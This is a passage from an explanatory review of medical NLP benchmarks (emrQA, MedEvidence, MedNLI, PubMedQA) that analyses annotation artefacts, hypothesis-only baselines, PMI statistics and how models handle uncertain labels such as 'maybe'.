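DocReader was also close to the highest score that the noisy answers allow. F1 measures how many words two answers share. The experts' answers scored an F1 of 74.7% against emrQA's on Medication and 95.4% on Relation, while DocReader scored about 70% and 95%. A better program could hardly score higher unless it learned where the line breaks fall.

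The performance of the best emrQA-trained model fell by 40% on new questions that medical experts wrote about notes from a different hospital database. Both the notes and the questions were new, so the drop could be due to one or both. Either way, a high score on emrQA was a poor guide to how well the model would read another hospital's records.

### MedEvidence

All the datasets so far have items that a model can answer from one passage or from general knowledge, but a doctor often has to weigh several studies that disagree. Researchers do this formally in systematic reviews, where they collect the studies on a question, judge how reliable each one is, and combine the results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 such reviews into a benchmark called MedEvidence. All the reviews come from Cochrane, an international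 non-profit that specialises in reviews of medical treatments.

Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education looked for statements in each review that compared a treatment with an alternative. They rewrote each statement as a question in a fixed form: is some outcome higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with the other? The answer is one of five labels: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" (the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion) or "insufficient data" (there was too little data to analyse).

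The model gets the studies that the reviewers used, but not the review. The annotators checked that these studies contained enough information. Reviewers who combine studies give more weight to those with more precise results, and the annotators kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the total weight reported usable figures. The final set has 284 questions and 329 studies, of which 114 are included in full and the rest as abstracts.

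One question is whether more patients survive to leave hospital when an untrained bystander gives continuous chest compressions than when the bystander pauses to give rescue breaths. None of the three studies found a significant difference, and a model given the studies answered "no difference". But the larger combined sample showed 21% better survival with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%), so the correct label is "higher".

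Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Clinicians who tried a sample of the questions did better than either. Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better than those that don't. Extra training on medical text didn't help models and usually made them worse. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, with little gain beyond that.

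As a partial-input baseline, the researchers also gave five of the models the questions without the studies. DeepSeek V3 fell to 32.4%, so it had used the studies. GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 56.4% to 42.8%, well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five labels. It may have memorised some of the reviews or guessed from the kind of treatment.

The models were not sceptical enough of weak studies, which is the most important finding for medicine. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and they seldom chose that label. For example, two studies compared early and delayed HIV treatment in patients at risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction. One found no significant difference, and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases,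 the diagnosis is subjective, and in one study the people making the diagnosis knew which treatment each patient had received.

Accuracy also rose steadily with the reviewers' rating of how certain the evidence was. This partly repeats the previous finding, because most "uncertain effect" questions have low ratings. The pattern remained when models were instructed to note each study's design and grade its evidence.

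The format may explain some of the apparent lack of scepticism. The question mentions only "higher, lower, or the same", and the instructions list the other two labels without defining them. A model that has not learned how Cochrane reviewers distinguish "no difference" from "uncertain effect" will lose marks even if it identifies a study's weaknesses, much as a model may misread "maybe" in PubMedQA. But the format can't explain answers like the one about HIV treatment, where the model accepted a positive result uncritically. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports a related weakness in a newer model, GPT-5. On questions from systematic reviews, GPT-5 beat the much smaller GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6%, and both were worse at rating the quality of the evidence than at giving the answer.

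The models also did much better when the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.5% when all the studies agreed and 41.2% when none did. However, the researchers counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer after reading that study alone, so its high score when all the studies agreed is not surprising.

Cochrane reviews are public, so a system that can search the web might simply find a review's conclusion. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later benchmark built on systematic reviews, has a test condition that hides the review and limits searches to what was available when the reviewers searched.

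### The artefacts that each method invites

Writers who know the label in advance tend to leave cues in their wording. This is a particular risk in MedNLI, where doctors wrote sentences to fit each label. Exam writers also know which option must be right and have to invent the others. BioASQ's experts choose their questions freely, so they have less reason to word "yes" and "no" questions differently.

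Templates largely avoid this problem because the wording is the same whatever the answer, but they make the questions repetitive. The two emrQA subsets contain 1.1 million questions but only 219 templates, and a model that has learned to handle those templates has little left to learn. MedEvidence also uses a fixed form, but the repetition does less harm because people chose each comparison by hand and the evidence differs from one review to the next.

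Questions that someone else wrote for another purpose may not have an even mix of answers. In PubMedQA, for example, 55% of the answers are "yes". BioASQ's experts don't have to balance their answers either, which is a good reason to score its yes/no questions by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, as the organisers have done since 2018. A builder could discard items until the labels were even, but that would cut PubMedQA from 1,000 questions to 330, because only 110 are labelled "maybe".

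## How do expert annotators give the answer away?

Writers who know the label in advance leave cues to it. Researchers first measured these cues on a large scale in natural language inference (NLI), where a model judges how a hypothesis relates to a premise. An NLI item resembles a PubMedQA item in that it has a text, a claim to check against the text, and one of three possible answers, although it isn't a question.

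### The discovery in crowdsourced data

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 items. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely true (labelled "entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral") and one that was definitely false ("contradiction"). Their instructions included an example with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and the sentences "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

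Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program, fastText, on the workers' sentences without the captions. The program uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each sentence. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters, phone calls and other sources, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

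In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The builders of the other four had adapted existing sentences instead of having people write hypotheses to fit a label, and in most cases people only judged the resulting pairs. Adapting sentences does not always prevent artefacts, though. In one dataset, a program had made hypotheses by swapping single words, and the bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences, so poor grammar predicted "not entailed".

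In SNLI, many of the clues were single words. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the sentences that Poliak and colleagues counted, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" also signalled a contradiction, because a person who is asleep cannot be doing what the caption describes. So did "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers took these words from the example in their instructions.

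The clues also affected the scores of models that saw both sentences. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues retrained answered 93.4% of the items correctly when fastText had also labelled them correctly, but only 72.7% of the rest. Some of these may be harder, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the model relied on shortcuts.

### How doctors wrote MedNLI

It would be natural to blame these clues on hurried, untrained crowd workers. MedNLI is a good test of that explanation, because doctors wrote it by the same method. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, took their premises from the "Past Medical History" sections of notes in MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised hospital records. They showed clinicians one sentence at a time, with these instructions:

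| What to write | Label | Example for "Patient has type II diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| A definitely true description of the patient | Entailment | "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" |
| A description that might be true | Neutral | "Patient has hypertension" |
| A definitely false description | Contradiction | "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" |

Four clinicians produced 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises in six weeks. Romanov and Shivade checked for artefacts themselves and reported, among the dataset's limitations, that a classifier given no premises scored 61.9.

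Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, repeated the check and then looked for the causes. Their fastText classifier, trained only on the doctors' sentences, reached a micro-F1 of 62.6 on the test set, against 33.3 for chance. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, so the classifier got 890 of the 1,422 test items right without any information about the patients. This is a little below its score on SNLI and well above its score on MultiNLI, both of which crowd workers wrote.

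Romanov and Shivade first trained standard reading models that saw both sentences, and the best scored 73.5%. The doctors' sentences alone were enough to achieve nearly three quarters of that model's lead over chance.

Some labels were easier to guess than others:

| Correct label | Guessed entailment | Guessed neutral | Guessed contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 255 | 151 | 68 |
| Neutral | 126 | 290 | 58 |
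| Contradiction | 69 | 60 | 345 |

The classifier found 73% of the contradictions but only 54% of the entailments, which it often mistook for neutral statements.

### Three habits

Herlihy and Rudinger suspected that the doctors had a stock way of writing each kind of sentence. They describe three such habits:

- *Naming a broader category.* To write something true, the doctor replaces a specific term with a general one. If the note mentions clindamycin, the new sentence mentions an antibiotic.
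- *Supplying a probable cause.* To write something that might be true, the doctor guesses at an explanation. If the note describes an altered mental state, the new sentence suggests a drug overdose.
- *Asserting that all is well.* To write something false, the doctor denies the problem. One premise in MedNLI is "Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified", and the contradiction is "the aorta is normal".

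To count these patterns, they ran a program that matches medical terms to Medical Subject Headings, a standard vocabulary arranged as a tree. Each entry's code starts with its parent's code, so diabetes mellitus (C19.246) comes under endocrine system diseases (C19). The program identified a broader category when a code in the doctor's sentence was the beginning of a code in the premise. For probable causes, it looked for entries such as smoking, alcoholism, obesity and homelessness in the doctor's sentence when the premise mentioned an illness, a drug or a procedure. For the third habit, it looked for a medical term that appeared in both sentences, along with a negation or a word such as "normal" or "healthy".

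If the doctors did not have these habits, a third of the pairs that fit each pattern should have each label. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the actual counts depart from this:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

where the sum runs over the three labels.

| Habit | Commonest label | Share of matching pairs with that label | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader category | Entailment | 45.2% | 59.15 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
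| Probable cause | Neutral | 57.8% | 111.05 | 7.7 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| All is well | Contradiction | 83.8% | 874.71 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |

All three habits are statistically significant, but the share of matching pairs that carry each label is more informative. A sentence that says all is well is almost always a contradiction. A broader category is a much weaker clue, since fewer than half of the matching pairs are entailments. Herlihy and Rudinger attribute this to the overlap in meaning between true and possibly true statements.

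The chi-squared values also limit how common the habits can be. For a given share, χ² rises with the number of matching pairs, so the values imply a maximum of about 930 pairs for the first habit, 410 for the second and 760 for the third. Together, these make up at most 15% of the dataset, so the classifier must also have relied on clues that these strict definitions miss.

### How much one word gives away

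Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a measure of how strongly a word is associated with a label. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ].

PMI is log₂ of the ratio of the label's share among the word's occurrences to the label's overall share. A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about the label, and a PMI of 1 means the label is twice as common as usual when the word is present.

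Suppose a word occurs 40 times in the doctors' sentences, 38 of them in contradictions. The contradiction label's share of the word's occurrences is 38/40 = 0.95 and its overall share is 0.333, so the PMI between the word and the label is log₂(0.95/0.333) = 1.51. The maximum with three equally common labels is log₂(3) = 1.58.

Any word that occurs only once reaches this maximum, so a misspelling that happened to be in a contradiction would outrank the example word, which has 38 of its 40 occurrences in contradictions. Herlihy and Rudinger therefore left out words that occur fewer than five times and used add-50 smoothing, which adds 50 to each word's count under every label before the PMI is calculated. The example word's count in contradictions then becomes 88 out of 190, and its PMI falls to 0.47.

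| Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | PMI with add-50 smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 38 | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 380 | 1.51 | 1.23 |

Smoothing puts words with a lot of evidence first. The smoothed numbers are useful for ranking words, but they no longer describe how strongly any one word predicts its label. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 instead of 50 because SNLI is much larger.

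The resulting lists for MedNLI match the three habits fairly well. Eight of the top 15 terms for contradiction begin with "normal", such as "normal vision" and "normal heart rhythm". The neutral list includes "smoking", "obesity" and several common complaints, such as joint pain. The entailment list has vague expressions such as "high risk" and "comorbidities" (the patient's other illnesses).

No term on these lists appears in more than 0.42% of the sentences with its label. This is partly because Herlihy and Rudinger treated each medical phrase as one term, so occurrences of "normal" are split among many rare terms. The classifier used individual words, so it could learn from "normal" wherever it appeared. But the low percentages also suggest that the classifier's score comes from many small clues, and that deleting a few words would not fix the dataset. Sentence length helped to identify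 the label in SNLI but not in MedNLI, where the median is five words for all three labels.

### Is every telltale word an artefact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the answer. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic remark, and so reads the whole sentence. They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given the presence of any single word. They count any word that breaks this rule as an artefact, whatever the reason.

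This definition comes with a simple test. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ).

For the word with 38 out of 40, z is (0.95 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 40), or about 8.3. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, so they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a z of only 1.4.

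The z-test also finds common words that lean slightly towards one label. A word that occurs 4,000 times, with 40% of those occurrences in contradictions, has a PMI of 0.26, but its z is 8.9, higher than that of the example word. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are hard to spot by eye. Gardner and colleagues showed that such words affect models. They gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. On average, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words with the highest z for that label than for those with the lowest.

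The main objection is that some of these words matter to the answer. Changing "the aorta is normal" to "the aorta is diseased" changes the label, so a careful reader has to consider "normal". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties that the strict view treats as one. A word is *necessary* to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it to another item would produce the label. A film director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good review, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, and "normal" in MedNLI is similar, so a model should use such words but not rely on them alone.

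The two kinds of word need different tests. A researcher can swap one director's name for another and check that the model's answer stays the same. To test "normal", the researcher has to keep the word and change the premise, for instance by pairing "the aorta is normal" with a note about a clear scan. The new premise may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the word. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of items in which the premise contains most of the hypothesis's words but does not imply the hypothesis. The model got 93.6% right on one set and 56.2% on the other, which also had sentence structures that were rare in the model's training data.

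Another objection is that hardly any real text could meet the strict standard. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with a tiny artificial language for restaurant reviews. For every word to be uninformative, reviewers would have to use negation exactly half the time in both favourable and unfavourable reviews. A richer language would add more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the subject can determine which correlations are harmful, and suggests focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it.

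Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single words is not enough. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would remove all the clues but leave nothing to learn. They also argue that models should keep some default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave a lot unsaid.

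Medicine has many such defaults. The patients in MIMIC-III were in intensive care, so a claim that one of them is perfectly healthy would usually be false no matter who wrote it. Poliak and colleagues found a comparable case in a dataset about who or what is sentient. Their classifier correctly guessed, without seeing the premise, that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. They point out that this is not exactly wrong, but that such items don't test whether a model can draw a conclusion from a text.

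The objections are right about what a model should learn, and not every correlation should be called an artefact. But they do not make MedNLI a good test of reading. If a model can get an item right without the premise, a correct answer is not evidence that it read the premise, whether the clue came from a doctor's habit or from a fact about intensive care. Facts about intensive care also cannot fully explain why "normal" is such a strong clue. One premise reports that an examination of the patient's stomach and bowel was "ultimately negative", meaning that it found nothing wrong. A doctor could have written "the colonoscopy was normal" as the true statement. The writers had many such chances to use "normal" in true statements and seem to have taken few of them.

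### Why expertise does not protect

Medical training helps people get the label right, but it doesn't make their sentences less predictable. In a pilot study, Romanov and Shivade asked one radiologist to label the pairs another had written. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is good for such a difficult task, but it isn't evidence against artefacts, since these don't make individual labels wrong.

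The instructions are a more likely cause of these patterns than any lack of skill. They give the writer a label to aim for and examples of how to reach it. In the diabetes example, "a chronic condition" is a broader category, and the statement about normal insulin levels describes good health. The neutral example, hypertension, is a common condition that often accompanies diabetes, and Herlihy and Rudinger found common conditions in the neutral sentences. Doctors who copied the examples would have produced much the same patterns.

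Time pressure probably made this worse. If the four clinicians shared the work equally and worked five days a week, each wrote about 117 sentences a day. An annotator can write a true sentence most quickly by making the premise vaguer, and a false one by denying it. Herlihy and Rudinger note that busy experts have a rational motive to write correct but trivial sentences.

When a team has only four writers, one person's favourite phrases can make up a noticeable part of the dataset, and a model can learn them unless the builders split the data by annotator. Gardner and colleagues argue that adding annotators would help average out personal habits, but not habits everyone picks up from the same instructions.

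Collecting more sentences in the same way would not help either. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of two equally common labels. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the sentence with probability r and starts again. The other label then accounts for 1/(2 − r) of the word's occurrences. If r is 0.5, that share is two thirds, however many sentences people write. A larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect and easier for a program to learn.

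Two experiments outside medicine support the view that the artefacts come mostly from the task. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) gave MultiNLI's writing task to a pool of 19 professional annotators, who received regular feedback and warnings against systematic patterns. A classifier given only their sentences scored 57.9%, compared with 56.8% on an equally large sample of the crowd workers' data. The word "never" appeared 255 times in the professionals' sentences, 231 of them in contradictions.

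Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's annotator instructions to language models. Classifiers that saw only the models' sentences scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for similar classifiers on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentences, because it contradicts most captions, in which people are doing something else. GPT-4's labels were still at least as accurate as SNLI's. Proebsting and Poliak checked samples by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more, but a benchmark builder who replaces scarce doctors with a model should not expect the artefacts to disappear.

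### Redesigning the task

One response is to filter out the easy items after annotators have written them, as Herlihy and Rudinger tried on MedNLI. But they recommend changing the task itself, and propose two ways to do it.

The first remedy is to treat annotation as a problem of incentives. The task should demand less mental effort from the doctors and reward them for statements that would be useful in practice. "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" is true of someone with diabetes, but it gives a hospital almost no useful information.

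The other proposal is for the builders to list conclusions that matter for some purpose, so that doctors no longer have to invent sentences. The doctors would choose which conclusions fit a given note and label, or say that they need more information. The same conclusion could then be true of one patient and false of another, so its wording would reveal less about the label.

Herlihy and Rudinger did not test either idea, but researchers have tried similar ones on general text. Bowman and colleagues compared several ways of writing the sentences, with 8,500 training items for each:

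| What the annotators did | Accuracy without the premise | Accuracy with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote new sentences about one sentence | 57.9% | 84.8% |
| Wrote new sentences about a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% |
| Edited a similar sentence from elsewhere | 45.1% | 82.5% |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% |

Editing a copy of the premise worked best. A classifier that couldn't see the premise lost most of its advantage over chance, while a model that saw both sentences scored only two points lower. Editing took about as long as writing from scratch. Bowman and colleagues nevertheless call their main results negative, because they wanted better training data and models trained on the edited sentences did worse on other language tasks. That drawback matters much less for a benchmark, whose purpose is to test models.

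Incentives have had a more modest effect. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists examine crowd workers' sentences after each of several rounds. The linguists banned the words with the highest PMI for each label and offered small bonuses for harder kinds of sentences, such as those relying on background knowledge. Models scored about five points lower on the resulting items than on ordinary ones, with no obvious loss of quality. Training on these items did not make models better at other datasets.

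There is less evidence on having annotators choose instead of write. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, had a program pair up sentences and asked annotators only to label them. Models trained on these pairs did no better on other datasets than models trained on examples that annotators wrote. Again, this is evidence about training data more than about tests. The four datasets where Poliak and colleagues found no gain give more reason for optimism, since people had not written those hypotheses specifically for the dataset either.

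Herlihy and Rudinger warn that any correction can also create a new pattern. If doctors may not use "normal" in false statements, the word becomes a sign that a statement is true. For people who edit existing items, Gardner and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that about half of the edits involving any given word should change the label. In a set of edited yes/no questions, the label changed in about 43% of the edits involving a typical word, and nearly all the single-word clues disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, the label changed every time, and the clues were as common as before.

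Builders therefore need to check the finished dataset, and some checks are much weaker than others. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models scored only 21% to 29% without the premises, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But the researchers appear to have used finished models without training them on the hypotheses, so the models could not learn the writers' habits. The low scores may mean only that the models often answered "neutral", which is sensible when there is no premise. These are F1 scores, and if they are averaged over the three labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would get about 17%. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as Herlihy and Rudinger did, would be a much stronger test.

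## Can PubMedQA be answered without reading the abstract?

Nobody wrote PubMedQA's questions to fit a label, so the writing habits that give away answers in MedNLI should matter less here. But a model could still score well without the intended reasoning by guessing from the question alone, looking for telling phrases in the abstract instead of comparing the figures, or never answering "maybe", the hardest label.

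### Guessing from the question

In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much a search engine helps models answer medical questions. For the baseline without search, they deleted the abstracts from PubMedQA's 500 test items and had six models think step by step before choosing "yes", "no" or "maybe". They did the same with 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ.

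| Model | PubMedQA, question only | BioASQ, question only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.0% | 74.3% |
| Mixtral | 35.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| MEDITRON | 53.4% | 68.4% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 55.8% | 63.1% |

Five of the six models did worse on PubMedQA than a program that always answers "yes", which scores 55.2%. The three models that did best on BioASQ did worst on PubMedQA, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the low scores.

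A more likely reason is the option to answer "maybe", which BioASQ doesn't have and which is correct for only 11% of PubMedQA items. Suppose a model answers "maybe" to a share m of the questions, whatever their labels. Suppose also that when it does commit itself on an item labelled "yes" or "no", it is right with probability s. Then

accuracy = 0.11m + 0.89s(1 − m).

With s at 75%, a model would score 67% if it never answered "maybe", but only 39.6%, the same as GPT-4, if it answered "maybe" to about half of the questions. A model with a fair amount of knowledge of the subject can therefore score lower than a program with none.

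Xiong and colleagues don't report how often each model chose each answer, but another of their results suggests that GPT-3.5 overused "maybe". When they gave it passages from textbooks, a clinical reference work or Wikipedia, which seldom cover the findings of a particular study, its score fell to between 22% and 31%. Random guessing between "yes" and "no", in any proportion, has an expected score of at least 33.8%. Unless the passages misled GPT-3.5, it must have answered "maybe" very often.

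Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*. They replaced "maybe" with "Unanswerable", told six models to choose it when unsure, and tested them on the same 500 questions with and without the abstracts.

| Model | Accuracy with abstract | Accuracy without | "Unanswerable" without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 15.6% | 92% |
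| Vicuna | 36.4% | 17.0% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.2% | 22.2% | 78% |
| Mistral | 58.4% | 27.4% | 64% |
| Llama 2 | 52.6% | 34.8% | 30% |
| Flan-T5 | 73.2% | 56.8% | 0% |

The more often a model declined to answer without the abstract, the lower it scored. Declining is sensible when the model hasn't seen the study, so GPT-4o's 15.6% reflects sensible behaviour. These instructions encouraged models to decline, whereas Xiong and colleagues asked for "a definite answer", so the percentages in the last column don't apply to the earlier study. But they show that hedging can push a capable model far below the majority baseline.

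Overusing "no" could also lower a score, but GPT-3.5 seems to lean the other way. Wen and colleagues found that it strongly favoured "yes" in a sample of questions that it answered without the abstract when it should have declined. When they replaced key words in BioASQ questions with their opposites, for example in "Is Apelin usually decreased in diabetes?", GPT-3.5 still answered "yes" every time, so some of its correct answers evidently came from a tendency to say "yes".

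Habit may also explain the best score in the first table. PMC-LLaMA's 55.8% is only three questions more than always answering "yes", and adding relevant passages from a search engine gained it one more, though Xiong and colleagues take its score and MEDITRON's as a sign that training on medical text can help. Flan-T5, which never declined, beat the majority baseline by eight questions. The standard error on 500 questions is about 11 questions, so neither result is good evidence that the questions contain cues.

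More recent models have not done better. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the questions alone. Scores ranged from 38.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 53.6% for Kimi K2, all below the majority baseline.

These results do not rule out cues in the questions, because the researchers had not trained the models on the labelled questions. For instance, the answer might usually be "no" when a title asks whether a routine procedure is "necessary", and a trained classifier could learn that pattern.

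Jin and colleagues did not train a question-only classifier. Their closest experiment used a word-statistics program that also had access to the abstract. Its accuracy of 53.9% suggests that single words in the titles are not strong cues, although 450 training items are too few to reveal weak ones. A better test would be to train a classifier on questions from the unlabelled set, using the labels BioBERT gave them, which would need no new work by experts.

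### Matching words instead of comparing numbers

A model that does read the abstract may still avoid the arithmetic, because 75.5% of the abstracts in Jin and colleagues' sample put their numbers into words, such as "significantly lower" in the statin abstract. A model could answer many such items by checking whether the direction in the question matches the direction in the abstract:

| Question | Abstract has "significantly lower" | Abstract has "significantly higher" |
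|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment reduce the risk? | Yes | No |
| Does the treatment increase the risk? | No | Yes |

If the abstract reports "no significant difference", the answer to both questions is "no". These rules require some understanding of language, since the model has to identify which group and outcome the phrase refers to. But they don't require the quantitative reasoning that PubMedQA is meant to test, because the abstract already states the result of that reasoning.

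The word-statistics program's low accuracy might seem to show that such matching doesn't work. The program used the frequency of each word, with rare words counting more, and the amount of vocabulary shared by the question and the abstract. Across ten training schedules, its accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 57.6%, so even the best version got only about 12 more questions right than always answering "yes".

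This is weak evidence, because the program scored only 54.4% even when Jin and colleagues gave it each study's conclusion in place of the abstract. BioBERT scored 80.8% on the same task. If the program can't find the answer in "statin therapy seems to reduce AF development", its score on the abstracts doesn't show that they are free of verbal cues. It also ignores word order, so it can't identify which group had the lower rate.

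BioBERT's best score with the abstracts was 68.1%, about ten points above the word-statistics program. The extra points could come from understanding phrases, comparing figures, or both. Scoring a model separately on the abstracts that give only numbers could show which, but Jin and colleagues don't report this. The test set has roughly 100 such items, so for a model with 80% overall accuracy, a gap of less than about nine points between these and the items with verbal descriptions could plausibly be due to chance.

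Editing the abstracts would be a more sensitive method. A researcher could delete "significantly lower" from the statin abstract but leave the 16%, the 33% and the p-value, so the correct answer would still be "yes". Comparing each item with its edited version would control for other differences that may make abstracts with bare numbers harder.

### Never answering "maybe"

A system that never answers "maybe" gets all 55 "maybe" items in the 500-item test set wrong, which lowers its accuracy by at most 11 percentage points. The loss in macro-F1 is much greater, because the F1 for "maybe" is 0 and counts for a third of the average. Even with perfect F1 scores for "yes" and "no", the macro-F1 would be (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 66.7%.

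The real ceiling is slightly lower, because the system has to give the "maybe" items some other answer. Suppose it gets every "yes" and "no" item right and answers "yes" to all the "maybe" items. It then answers "yes" 331 times and is right 276 times, so

- for "yes", precision is 276/331 = 0.834, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.909;
- for "no", F1 is 1;
- for "maybe", F1 is 0.

Its accuracy is 89.0% and its macro-F1 is 63.6%. Labelling the "maybe" items "no" instead would lower macro-F1 to 62.0%, because the extra errors reduce F1 more for the smaller class.

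A January 2023 entry on PubMedQA's leaderboard looks very much like such a system. It combined GPT-3.5 with Z-Code++, a smaller Microsoft model.

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| BioBERT | 68.1% | 52.7% |
| One human annotator | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 + Z-Code++ | 79.6% | 55.8% |
| Perfect except on "maybe" | 89.0% | 63.6% |

The GPT-3.5 system got eight more questions right than the human annotator, but its macro-F1 was 16 points lower. A system with 79.6% accuracy that never answered "maybe" would have a macro-F1 between about 54% and 57%, depending on how its errors were distributed. The GPT-3.5 system's 55.8% is in the middle of that range, and with those scores it could have answered at most one or two of the 55 "maybe" questions correctly. The human annotator's accuracy and macro-F1 imply an F1 of roughly 0.5 on "maybe".

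BioBERT was 11.5 points less accurate than the GPT-3.5 system but seems to have been better at questions labelled "maybe". A system with BioBERT's accuracy that answered only "yes" or "no" would have a macro-F1 of at most about 48%, and BioBERT reached 52.7%.

Eleven systems on the leaderboard have a higher accuracy than the human annotator, but only one of them, the GPT-3.5 system, has a macro-F1 score, so the others may or may not have the same weakness. The difference matters to a doctor because a "maybe" can mean that a treatment helps some patients and not others.

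Models overuse "maybe" without the abstract and underuse it with the abstract, probably because the word has two meanings. Without an abstract, "maybe" is a natural way to say "I don't know". In the gold labels it means "it depends", and a model can identify these cases only by noticing that the results differ between conditions or groups.

One "maybe" question is whether rugby headgear prevents concussion. In the study, 62% of the players believed that it could, but only 33% of the coaches did. The abstract provides plenty of information, so a model told to answer "Unanswerable" when unsure has little reason to do so. When Wen and colleagues supplied the abstracts, GPT-4o chose "Unanswerable" for 38% of the "maybe" questions and 30% of the others. The other five models chose it at nearly the same rate for both groups.

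A similar problem occurs on MedEvidence, where models tend not to choose "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues found that even the better models often confused that label with "no difference".

### Do models use the evidence they are given?

Models do respond to the abstract. Flan-T5 scored 16 points higher on PubMedQA with the abstract than without it. When Wen and colleagues swapped in an abstract from an unrelated paper, the model answered "Unanswerable" to about 92% of the questions. It never gave that answer when it had no abstract.

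A harder question is whether a model would follow the evidence against its own knowledge. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this by altering the evidence in MedEvidence. They kept the 203 questions whose answer was "higher", "lower" or "no difference", and replaced the name of the treatment throughout each question and its studies. They left the results unchanged. Each question had four versions, with four kinds of replacement:

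| Replacement | Examples | What a model should know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | blirbex | Nothing |
| Another medical treatment | penicillin, insulin | It usually treats something else |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | It isn't a treatment |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas, heroin | It is dangerous |

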